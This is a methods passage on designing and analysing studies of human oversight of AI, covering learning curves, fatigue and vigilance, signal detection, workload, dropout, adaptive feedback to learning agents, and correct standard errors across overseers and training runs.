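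In the second case, the 2-point lead is an average of two different results. The critic adds 4 points for people who have never used it (76% against 72%) and nothing for people who have already learned from it (76% in both groups). An ordinary crossover can't show this difference because nobody in it repeats a method. But a study with 80 people would have only about a 20% chance of showing that the benefit differs between the two kinds of reviewer, so it can avoid the bias more reliably than it can explain it.

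Researchers can also add a third period, with half the participants following the order ABB and the other half BAA. They can then measure how each person's score changes when that person repeats a method, without the noise from differences between people. If carryover lasts for only one period and is the same whichever method comes next, 40 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in carryover, compared with 11% in the two-period design. The design suits studies of fatigue that soon wears off. It is less suitable for a critic that teaches people something, because a lasting lesson affects the second and third periods alike and may hardly show up in the change between them.

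## Modelling practice, fatigue and changing standards

A balanced schedule keeps ordinary practice from favouring either method, but it still produces a single average for people who were changing throughout the study. To find out how a method works for newcomers and after 200 cases, researchers have to estimate how the overseers change.

### The shape of a learning curve

People usually get faster with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists have mostly described this with one of two curves. If *T* is the time someone takes on their *n*th case, the power curve is:

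*T* = *L* + *R* × *n*^(−*b*)

The exponential curve is:

*T* = *L* + *R* × e^(−*a*(*n* − 1))

In both, *L* is the time the person would still need after unlimited practice and *R* is the time that practice can remove, so the first case takes *L* + *R*. The parameters *a* and *b* set the speed of learning.

On the exponential curve, each case removes the same share of the remaining removable time, whereas on the power curve that share keeps shrinking. With *b* = 0.5, the removable time halves between case 1 and case 4, halves again by case 16, and again by case 64.

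The choice of curve affects decisions about training. Suppose that after 100 cases a reviewer is still 10 seconds slower than their eventual best. On a power curve with *b* = 0.5, they will still be 5 seconds slower after 400 cases. On an exponential curve where the gap halves every 50 cases, they will by then be within a fifth of a second of their best.

Newell and Rosenbloom argued in 1981 that a power curve describes improvement with practice on so many tasks that it deserves to be called a law. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort replied in 2000 that the evidence came largely from averaging over people. When they fitted both curves to individual learners, an exponential curve fit better than a power curve in every unaveraged data set they examined.

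Two hypothetical reviewers show how averaging can mislead. Both start at 120 seconds per case and approach 60 with practice. The time above 60 seconds halves every 10 cases for the fast learner and every 50 cases for the slow learner.

| Earlier cases | Fast learner | Slow learner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 50 | 62 | 90 | 76 |
| 100 | 60 | 75 | 68 |
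| 150 | 60 | 68 | 64 |

After 50 cases, the average is 76 seconds, but one reviewer takes 62 and the other 90. Both reviewers follow exponential curves, yet their average looks like a power curve because its proportional decline slows. The part of the average time that practice can remove falls by 73% over the first 50 cases, 53% over the next 50 and 50% over the 50 after that. A manager who set the length of training from the average would keep the fast learner too long and release the slow learner too early.

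Under both curves, improvement is fastest at the start. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports clear exceptions. In most of the kinds of task it analysed, the data favoured a delayed exponential, in which fast improvement starts only after a while. Some oversight methods seem likely to show the same delay. A reviewer may get little from an AI critic until they discover which questions to ask it, and a study that ends before then will miss most of the benefit.

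### A model for each judgment

These curves describe speed. To model accuracy, researchers can use a mixed-effects logistic model, which predicts the log-odds that a judgment is correct. The model is called "mixed-effects" because it combines fixed effects, such as that of the method, with random effects for people and cases.

In this invented example, *M* is 0 for method A and 1 for method B. *S* is the share of the current session that the person has completed. *G* is the share of their eventual practice gain that they have reached. If they have already judged *E* cases, *G* = 1 − 2^(−*E*/50), so *G* is 0 for a newcomer, 0.5 after 50 cases and 0.75 after 100.

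log-odds = 0.85 + *person* + *case* − 0.25*M* + 0.5*G* − 0.3*S* + 0.5*MG*

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | A typical newcomer using A on a typical case | 0.85, or 70% correct |
| Person | How far this overseer is from typical | Standard deviation 0.5 |
| Case | How much easier or harder this case is | Standard deviation 1 |
| Method | B's advantage among newcomers | −0.25 |
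| Experience | The eventual gain from practice with A | +0.5 |
| Position | The change from the start of a session to its end | −0.3 |
| Method by experience | The extra gain from practice with B | +0.5 |

A newcomer who is one standard deviation better than typical gets 79% of typical cases right with A, and one who is equally far below gets 59%. The last term allows the gap between the methods to change. At the start of a session, the model predicts these scores for a typical person and case:

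| Earlier cases | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 65% |
| 50 | 75% | 75% |
| 200 | 79% | 82% |

If the researcher leaves out the method-by-experience term, the model estimates one constant gap, which is roughly an average over the experience people gained in the study. Suppose three studies compare the same methods using the same kind of people, and each person uses one method throughout. B would appear about 2 points behind in a study with 50 cases per person, level in one with 115, and about 2 points ahead in one with 400.

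People also differ in how much they gain from practice, as the two reviewers did, so the model should let that gain vary by person. Otherwise it treats 200 judgments by one fast learner as 200 separate pieces of evidence about practice, and the margin of error is too narrow. In a crossover, *E* must be split into two counts, total cases and cases judged with the current method, because someone on their 101st case may be using the current method for the first time. The model also needs separate terms for carryover.

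The form of *G* is an assumption. If the researcher replaces it with the logarithm of *E* + 1, the odds of a correct answer follow a power curve instead. A sensible check is to fit both versions, and a few different speeds of learning, and see whether the comparison between the methods changes. The form of *G* will heavily affect predictions for experience levels that nobody in the study reached.

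Finally, researchers should convert the results from log-odds back into percentages, then average over people and cases. The 70% above applies to a typical newcomer on a typical case. The average over all newcomers and cases would be about 67%, because log-odds and percentages don't rise in proportion.

### Why the study needs several sessions

In a single session, a person's tenth case is both the tenth they have ever judged and the tenth since they last rested. Experience and position in the session rise together, so no statistical model can separate their effects on the score. Using several sessions helps separate them, because position restarts with each session while experience keeps accumulating.

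Suppose practice adds 8 points during the first session, 4 during the second and 2 during the third, while fatigue takes away 6 points by the end of each session and a night's rest restores them.

| Session | First cases | Last cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 78% | 76% |
| 3 | 82% | 78% |

Someone who saw only the first session would report a 2-point practice effect and no fatigue. With all three sessions, the researcher can compare the first cases of each, when everyone is fresh, and see gains of 8 and 4 points. The rise from 72% at the end of the first session to 78% at the start of the second comes with almost no extra experience, so it reflects rest.

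Performance can change overnight for reasons other than rest. People may forget part of what they learned, which would hide some of the recovery, or think about the task and come back better at it. They may also need a few cases to warm up. Researchers can check the effect of rest by giving people breaks at randomly chosen points within a session, since a ten-minute break leaves less time for forgetting. They should also randomise the order of the cases, or a run of hard ones at the end will look like fatigue.

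Methods may tire people at different rates. If reading debates is more tiring than rating answers, the model should also include a method-by-position term, and researchers should report session length with the results.

### Planning by simulation

No simple formula gives the sample size for a model like this. Researchers can simulate the study instead:

1. Write down the model with plausible values for every term, preferably from a pilot.
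2. Draw imaginary people and cases at random, and generate a right or wrong answer for every judgment in the planned schedule.
3. Fit the planned model to these data, and record the estimate and its confidence interval.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The share of runs that detect the effect is the power of the study.

With 1,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The researcher should also run the simulation with the effect set to zero, to check that the false positive rate stays near 5%. Further runs should use less optimistic values for the other terms. If some participants are likely to leave early, some simulated participants should too.

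A rough calculation helps catch mistakes in the simulation code. In the example, B is about 2.3 points behind over the first 50 cases and 3.2 ahead over cases 151 to 200, a change of 5.5 points. With 50 cases in each block, chance alone gives a person's improvement a standard deviation of almost 9 points, and real differences in learning might raise it to 10. The formula for separate groups then gives 52 people per group. If the simulation shows good power with 15 per group, it probably omits something, most often the differences in how fast people learn.

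### Separating skill from threshold

Researchers can't tell from a model of correct answers whether an overseer has become more skilled or has only changed how readily they flag a case. Signal detection theory can separate the two if the researchers know which cases are faulty. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of faulty cases that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound cases that the overseer flags.

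The theory assumes that each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence of a fault, and that they flag it when the evidence exceeds their threshold. Faulty cases give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

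*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. Take an overseer whose results change over a study:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Late | 70% | 12% | 1.70 | 0.33 |

The overseer now flags fewer faulty cases and fewer sound ones, but discriminates between them equally well. Judged by hits alone, they would seem to have got worse, but if a tenth of the cases are faulty, their accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, which would look like an improvement.

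One person's results leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases at each stage, the margin of error on the change in sensitivity is almost 0.6, so a moderate change in skill could go unnoticed. Pooling many overseers fixes this, and a regression can do it without averaging away their differences. The researcher models whether the overseer flagged the case:

chance of flagging = Φ(−*c* + *d′X*)

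Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a share, and *X* is ½ for a faulty case and −½ for a sound one. The terms for person, case, method, experience and position go inside the brackets as before. An effect of experience on its own means the threshold is moving, while an effect of experience multiplied by *X* means skill is changing.

When false alarms are very rare, it is hard to tell a stricter threshold from a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that both reduce hits, and only the false alarms distinguish them. Suppose the false-alarm rate starts at 1% and the hit rate falls from 80% to 70%. If the threshold rose and sensitivity stayed the same, the false-alarm rate should fall to about 0.4%. If sensitivity declined, it might stay at 1%. In 100 sound cases, that is the difference between 0.4 and 1 expected false alarms, which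 is too small to detect. The test set therefore needs plenty of sound cases that look suspicious.

If faulty cases are added until they make up half of the test, reviewers will probably flag more readily than they would at work. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people looked for a slightly larger disk in rows of six, and the share of rows that contained one ranged from 2% to 36%. Hit and false-alarm rates were both higher when targets were more common.

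Signal detection also assumes that the overseer read every case. Suppose the early overseer in the table begins to approve every fifth case unread. Their hits fall to 64% and their false alarms to 16%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.35 and a threshold of 0.32. They seem to have become less skilled and less ready to flag, although they judge the cases they do read just as before. A few obvious faults scattered among the cases would reveal the unread approvals, since an overseer who was reading should catch nearly all of them. A record of how long each case stayed open would also reveal them.

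### What happens during a long watch

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps. The longer people watched, the more jumps they missed. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, and it comes earlier on harder tasks.

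*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed targets and slow responses. If only one of two oversight methods includes natural pauses or shows people their results, those features may explain part of its advantage late in a session. A company could perhaps get the same benefit as the pauses by adding timed breaks to the other method.

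Researchers still disagree about whether people lose sensitivity during a watch or become more reluctant to report what they see. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's threshold for reporting became stricter but their sensitivity didn't fall, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. The two pairs' tasks differed in several ways, including pace. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites work attributing much of the decline in performance to shifts in threshold. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop attending to the display for a while. Such lapses are hard to distinguish from the other two changes using standard signal detection measures.

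At a symposium in 1961, a participant reported that practice from one day to the next increased correct detections and reduced false ones. Broadbent explained this as a gain in sensitivity, but suspected that the decline within a watch came from a change in the threshold. If he was right, experience and position in the watch affect different parts of the judgment, which is another reason to give them separate terms in the model.

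The time course may not carry over to most oversight. Mackworth's observers couldn't go back to a target they had missed, whereas a code reviewer can reread a change and take a break whenever they like. Watching an AI agent work in real time, ready to stop it, is much closer to Mackworth's task.

### Measuring workload

Two methods can be equally accurate even if one leaves people exhausted. The usual way to measure this is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did (where 100 is the worst). In the original version, they also pick which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload, and these choices are used to weight the ratings. Many researchers skip this step and take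 a plain average.

That average can hide what matters:

| | Mental | Physical | Time | Own performance | Effort | Frustration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Method B | 40 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

People using A may need shorter sessions, while people using B probably need more time per case. Physical demand hardly matters at a desk, but it still makes up a sixth of the score and dilutes differences on the other scales.

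People also rate the whole session from memory after it ends, and they compare the task with whatever they did before. An overseer who has stopped checking may honestly report that the work is easy. A fall in workload is an improvement only if sensitivity does not fall too, so researchers should report the two together. Where the design allows it, they should also compare ratings from the same person, because people use the scales differently.

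### Six months with two displays

Few studies follow people long enough to see their performance level off. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had six people run a simulated heating plant almost every working day for six months, adjusting pumps, valves and heaters to meet targets for temperature and flow. Three used a conventional display of the equipment's settings. The other three used an ecological interface, which also showed the physical relationships behind the readings, such as the balance of energy entering and leaving a tank.

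After long practice, the two groups took about the same time on average. But even after months of experience, people with the conventional display remained less consistent and occasionally took much longer than usual. Analysts who compared only the averages would conclude that the displays were equal. In oversight, occasional very bad results may matter most, so analysts should also model whether scores remain more variable under one method.

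With only three people per group, even a complete split between the groups would happen by chance 10% of the time. The study's strength is how well it describes each person. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, note that participants' lack of initial training is another limitation of this research. Some participants relied on the display without thinking about what it showed, and learned little about the plant.

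Borst and colleagues tried to correct this in a study of air traffic control. They taught 16 students the same rules for keeping aircraft apart, then let half of them practise with an ecological display. The experiment lasted only two days. In the final sessions, when nobody had the display, the groups did not differ significantly in performance, though the students who had used it reasoned more laboriously and pursued goals beyond avoiding conflicts. With eight people in each group, a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

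Results for novice pilots were closer to those of the six-month study. Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness*, found that those with an ecological display flew better at first and more consistently, without reporting more mental effort. Once performance had levelled off, the groups no longer differed significantly. Researchers running a short trial of that display would have measured its largest benefit, and might have found none if they had compared only fully trained pilots.

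### Quitting as a result

How long overseers are willing to continue is part of how well a method works, but analysts often drop those who leave a study early or treat their missing judgments as a nuisance. When the weaker overseers leave, average accuracy also rises, which can be mistaken for learning.

A model with a term for each person can correct for weaker overseers quitting, because their earlier scores show that they were weak. The correction is less reliable when people quit for a reason their scores don't yet show, such as a sudden loss of interest that would have made their next 50 judgments careless.

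In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) had twenty students help a simulated agent drive an underpowered car up a hill. Ten gave evaluative advice, pressing a key to approve or disapprove of the agent's last action. The other ten gave informative advice, telling it to go left or right next. Each student decided when to stop, either because they thought the agent had learned the task or because they were tired of advising.

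Students who gave informative advice advised on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037), and Bignold and colleagues conclude that they were willing to help for longer. But the number of steps with advice depends on both how often people advise and how long they stay. The informative group also advised on almost twice as large a share of the available steps, which could account for most of the difference. The paper doesn't report how many minutes people stayed.

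The difference in that share is uncertain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they raised the threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.1146, citing the small sample. Another result they call significant has a p-value of exactly 0.1146, which suggests they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

The informative advice was also about twice as accurate, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Much of that difference may come from timing. Students had half a second to respond to each step, and a late "go left" was usually still right on the next step, while a late "bad move" could be applied to a different action. The result is therefore better evidence of which method tolerates slow reactions than of which one people understand better.

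Researchers should record when each person stops and ask why. They can then model the chance that someone who is still working will stop at each case, with terms for method, experience and position. If that chance is a constant 1% per case with one method and 2% with another, people will judge an average of 100 cases with the first and 50 with the second. If they are right 75% of the time with the first method and 80% with the second, they will supply an average of 75 and 40 correct judgments respectively. A company that relies on volunteers might prefer the first method, while one with salaried reviewers would care more about accuracy and about whether the second method drives people to resign.

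Stopping out of satisfaction and stopping from exhaustion need separate models because they mean opposite things, but we can't tell which applied in this trial. Earlier work had found that agents learn faster from informative advice, so the students who gave it may have had reason to stop sooner, because the agent no longer needed their advice.

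## Comparing methods when the agent also learns

In the experiment just described, the students advised a simulated car that improved as they worked. In such studies, the agent's behaviour affects the overseer's judgments, and those judgments affect the agent's later behaviour. If agents trained with two methods end up with different scores, the difference may be due to the methods, what the overseers learned, the training algorithm, or luck.

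### Praise that depends on the agent

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action on its own merits or against what the agent usually does. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. After every step, they set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward), with 0 for doing nothing.

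MacGlashan and colleagues told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples of each level. The dog actually followed a script and learned nothing. For two rounds, bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so the first step was the same for all of them. The researchers compared the feedback people gave on that step.

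| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People rated the step higher when a dog that had been bad took it than when either of the other dogs did (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). The evidence that they rewarded the step is weaker, because the average rating of +9.8 is significantly above zero only on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

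This is called policy-dependent feedback, because an agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. MacGlashan and colleagues model it with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent usually does here

Suppose the routes across green, around the detour and along the shortest path are worth 2, 6 and 10 points. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good one. The results fit this only partly. An alright dog that repeats its usual route should get neutral feedback, but people gave it the lowest average rating of the three. They may have compared the detour with the route they wanted as well as with the dog's past behaviour, or lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of correction.

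Policy-dependent feedback can look like fatigue. Earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training continues, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that either could explain the decline. Someone who judges an action by its advantage will stop praising it once the agent does it reliably. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by making the agent suddenly worse, since an alert overseer should start giving feedback again and a tired one may not.

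A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and that simple interventions could influence those beliefs. Researchers should therefore describe the agent's abilities in the same words to all overseers, whichever method they use.

### Ratings that shift within ten minutes

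More recently, Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed recordings of 50 people who rated agents continuously as the agents learned to play three video games. Each person watched one game for five minutes and each of the others for ten. They found that the same person often gave very different ratings to clips from different times that showed nearly identical behaviour. The pattern was weaker in a bowling game than in a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek.

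Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to pursue the goal. But the clips show only that ratings varied, and distraction or late reactions would cause similar variation. Their method for correcting the problem provides better evidence.

Pref-GUIDE converts ratings into comparisons between clips that a person saw within the same five seconds. Each five-second window holds ten clips, which gives 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, they count as a tie. A reward model is then trained on these comparisons to predict how much people would like a piece of behaviour. It is used to continue training the agent after the person has left.

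When Ji and Chen removed the time window and compared clips from the whole session, the resulting agents did worse. Purely random errors probably wouldn't cause this, because clips from different stages of training usually differ more in quality and should be easier to rank. The result suggests that people's standards drifted, or at least that their errors lasted longer than a few seconds. The disadvantage of the window is that it prevents direct comparisons between the agent's early and late behaviour.

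With ratings from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this method did better in all three games than an earlier one that learned from the raw ratings. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. A second version, in which 50 reward models (one per person) vote on each pair, did best overall. But it trains each agent on 50 people's judgments, while the earlier method uses one person's, so the comparison isn't fair for someone with a fixed amount of human time. Ji and Chen also compared voting with a single reward model trained on everyone's ratings. This comparison is fairer, and voting still did better in the two harder games.

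### Teachers who adapt to the learner

People who give demonstrations also adapt. In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), Zang, Tian and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to two ways of teaching an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man. The batch group demonstrated 30 games without seeing what the agent had learned. The interactive group demonstrated 15 games, then watched the agent play and could take over to correct it up to 15 times. Agents in both groups learned from 90 games in total, including games they played by themselves.

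The interactive group used fewer demonstrations, 24 on average, but the evidence that it trained better agents is weak. Zang and colleagues compared the groups after many different games, and their p-values of 0.02 to 0.04 for the last three games appear to be one-sided. With two-sided tests, only the final game's p-value would be below 0.05, and only slightly.

People in the interactive group changed how they played more when their agents started out worse. The agent's early score accounted for 83% of the variation in how much they changed. Zang and colleagues conclude that people adapt to the learner, and 70% of the group said they had changed their strategy. But the group had only ten people, and bad agents were not randomly assigned. A person who plays erratically may train a poor agent and also appear to change strategy. Randomly assigning people agents of different quality would avoid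 this problem.

Even if the interactive method is better, the person's adaptation may not be the reason. Corrections start from situations where the agent has just made a mistake, so they cover the cases it most needs to learn. A person who never changed strategy could still help more by correcting mistakes than by playing another full game.

People can also adapt to an agent that isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script, but people still exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it learn. A scripted agent is therefore a useful control, because changes in the overseer's teaching can't be a response to real learning.

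### Believing that the agent learns from you

People may rate differently when they think their ratings matter. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students press keys to reward or punish an agent playing Tetris. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The feedback actually trained an agent in both groups.

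The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. The Bayes factors were 4.67 for frequency and 4.28 for performance, so the data were more than four times as likely if the groups did not differ as under a standard range of possible differences. This is moderate evidence that the belief matters little in Tetris.

Other experiments did find an effect. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Across five experiments, people who knew their choices would train an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, even when they couldn't benefit from the training. In three further experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), people training an AI rejected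 unfair offers even though accepting could have earned them more.

These results are compatible. A good move in Tetris is the same whether or not anyone learns from the judgment, but a person deciding whether to accept an unfair offer has an extra reason to refuse if an AI will copy the choice. Overseers' belief that an AI is learning from them probably matters more when they judge fairness or tone than when they check facts.

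Treiman and colleagues also found that people kept their changed behaviour when they repeated the task and were told that it would no longer train an AI. Because of this carryover effect, if the same people rate answers first for training and then for evaluation, the second set of ratings may not show how they would normally judge.

### Why the agent's score is hard to interpret

A researcher who compares ratings with pairwise comparisons has to turn each kind of feedback into a trained agent, and the choice of algorithm can decide which method wins. Suppose the agents reach these scores:

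| Feedback | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 60 | 72 |
| Comparisons | 68 | 70 |

Comparisons lead ratings by 8 points with algorithm X but trail them by 2 with algorithm Y. A study that used only one algorithm would miss that the better method depends on the algorithm. Sometimes no single algorithm can use both kinds of feedback, as with the demonstrations and keypresses in the 2011 pilot. A study in this situation compares two combinations of method and algorithm, and researchers should describe the result that way.

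An algorithm can also handle good feedback wrongly. TAMER, which Knox and colleagues used in their Tetris experiment, treats feedback as a fixed label for an action. If a person stops praising an action because the agent has mastered it, the agent can unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this happening with a robot. Their alternative, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's current behavior. An agent's failure under TAMER is therefore weak evidence that its overseer gave bad feedback.

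The overseer's skill also affects the score. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), guidance on how to teach improved both people's teaching and what the robots learned, while an unguided control group showed no significant improvement. If a method happens to make people better teachers, its agents may do better for that reason. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) measured more directly what people learn from working with an agent. After teaching one task with the agent's guidance, people chose demonstrations for a similar task they had not taught with guidance, and the researchers scored the agent trained on those demonstrations.

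Finally, some of the agent's improvement may not come from feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared language-model agents that received feedback with agents that simply tried again. Much of the improvement came from the extra attempts, though feedback from the strongest outside teachers added substantially more. A study of human oversight should therefore include agents that get the same number of attempts, or the same training time, without human feedback.

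### Designs that separate the causes

Each person needs a fresh agent for each method. If someone trains an agent from 40 points to 60 with method A and then continues with method B, method B starts with a better agent that has less room to improve. Researchers should use the same set of starting agents for both methods, so that neither method gets better ones by chance. The order of the methods still has to vary from person to person, because people remember the first agent and may judge a clumsy new one harshly after an hour with a competent one.

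Researchers can find out how the overseer changes by saving versions of the agent during training, called checkpoints, and showing them in shuffled order. In an ordinary session, the agent improves while the overseer gains experience and tires. With shuffling, some overseers see a good agent early and others see one late.

The shuffling should keep several clips from one checkpoint together. If every clip comes from a different checkpoint, the overseer can't tell how the agent usually behaves, and any policy-dependent feedback will disappear. Researchers can then insert the same test clip into each block. Here are invented ratings of one such clip on a scale of 1 to 10:

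| | Among clips of a poor agent | Among clips of a good agent |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Late in the session | 6.5 | 5.0 |

In a live session, people would see the poor agent early and the good agent late, so the clip's rating would fall from 7 to 5. The shuffled version shows that 1.5 points of this fall come from comparison with a better agent and 0.5 from time spent on the task.

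Researchers can compare the algorithms by replaying recorded feedback. They save everything that overseers said or did, then train one agent with each algorithm on the same data, so neither algorithm can benefit from a more skilful overseer. Ji and Chen did this, and also started every agent from the checkpoint saved when its overseer had left.

Replay worked well for Ji and Chen because they wanted to compare what happens after the person leaves. It is less suitable for comparing algorithms that learn while the person watches, because the recorded feedback was a reaction to one agent. A different algorithm would have behaved differently and received different feedback. If replay favours an algorithm, a small live study should test whether it still does better with people who can respond to it.

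A second experiment by Knox and colleagues shows how to separate an agent's behaviour from its responsiveness. They made some Tetris agents play worse when the student training them gave less feedback. As a yoked control, they paired each of these students with another whose agent misbehaved according to the first student's record, regardless of what the second student did. Both groups saw misbehaviour, but only the first group's agents misbehaved in response to their own trainers.

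Among students who trained their agents successfully, those with the responsive agents gave the most feedback, though the difference from those whose agents always tried their best was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Among all the students, the agents that always tried their best learned more than either misbehaving kind, so more feedback didn't mean better training. Knox and colleagues suggest finding out why by relabelling the same moves with a fixed scoring rule. If the agents' results still differed, the cause would be the moves they had tried and not the quality of the feedback.

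Whatever the design, the person who trained an agent shouldn't be its only judge. Researchers can freeze the final agents and have other people score them without knowing which method produced each one. In games and simulations, they can use a known reward instead. Knox and colleagues saved each agent after every 80 moves and had it play 20 games without further learning. By the end of the second experiment, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100. An average would describe few of them, so it also helps to report how many agents learned to play at all.

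A known reward is objective, but it may not match what overseers wanted. If people train a robot to move gently and the reward counts only speed, the better method could get the lower score. Blind human judges can consider qualities like gentleness, but they apply their own standards.

### Counting overseers instead of training runs

The same feedback can produce a good agent in one training run and a poor one in the next, because training involves random choices. Researchers should therefore train several agents from each person's feedback, but they should not treat these agents as independent evidence about the method.

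Suppose 20 overseers use a method, and the researcher trains five agents from each person's feedback. Typical scores vary between overseers with a standard deviation of 8 points, and between runs for the same overseer with a standard deviation of 6. The standard error of the average score is:

√(8²/20 + 6²/100) = √(3.2 + 0.36) = 1.9 points

An analyst who treats the 100 results as independent would combine the two sources of variation into a standard deviation of 10, divide by √100, and get a standard error of 1.0. This is too small because there are still only 20 people. Repeating the training reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but gives no information about how other overseers would do.

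| Overseers | Runs per overseer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 1.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 |

When two methods are compared using separate groups of 20 overseers each, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.7 points, but the mistaken calculation gives 1.4. A 4-point lead would then appear to have a p-value of about 0.005 instead of about 0.14. If the methods were equally good, the mistaken analysis would report a significant difference about 30% of the time.

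The simplest solution is to average the five runs for each overseer and analyse the 20 averages. A mixed-effects model with a term for each overseer also accounts for repeated runs by the same overseer, and it handles missing runs better.

Replay makes the comparison more precise because each person's feedback goes into both algorithms. Suppose one algorithm's advantage varies between overseers with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five runs per algorithm for each of the 20 overseers, the standard error of the difference is √[(3² + 2 × 6²/5)/20], or 1.1 points. The researcher should again calculate one difference per person.

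*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compares a new algorithm, R4, with an earlier one over repeated runs. Of the eight people who rated clips of simulated robots, seven rated a robot arm and six rated a hopping robot. The researchers used 100 of each person's ratings to train five reward models with each algorithm, then trained one agent with each reward model. Each algorithm therefore produced 35 agents for the arm and 30 for the hopper. The hopping agents earned an average reward of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier algorithm (p = 0.0055), and R4 also did better with the arm (p = 0.0047).

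These p-values seem to be based on fewer results than there were agents. For the hopper, the published averages, standard deviations and test results match a comparison of six results per algorithm, which is the number of people who rated it. For the arm, they match five, although seven people rated it. The analysts may have averaged over people and compared the five training runs, which would account for luck in training but not for differences between raters. Both tests also treat the two algorithms' results as unrelated, even though they came from the same people's ratings. Testing the difference between the algorithms for each person would probably have been more sensitive.

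The participants rated a fixed set of clips, so they had no learning agent to adapt to. The study therefore compares the algorithms fairly on those ratings, but it doesn't show which algorithm would be better for a person training an agent live.

### Overlapping raters in a long programme

A company may evaluate an agent for months while engineers update it and reviewers come and go. In the October working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 recorded job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. Reviewers scored the interviews in 14 batches on criteria such as delays, interruptions and sound quality.

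The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a second reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. After correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. By the batch of 10 August, the second reviewer was scoring 43% of the interviews, which lowered the average by 0.34 standard deviations (0.43 × 0.79) and hid most of the improvement since early May.

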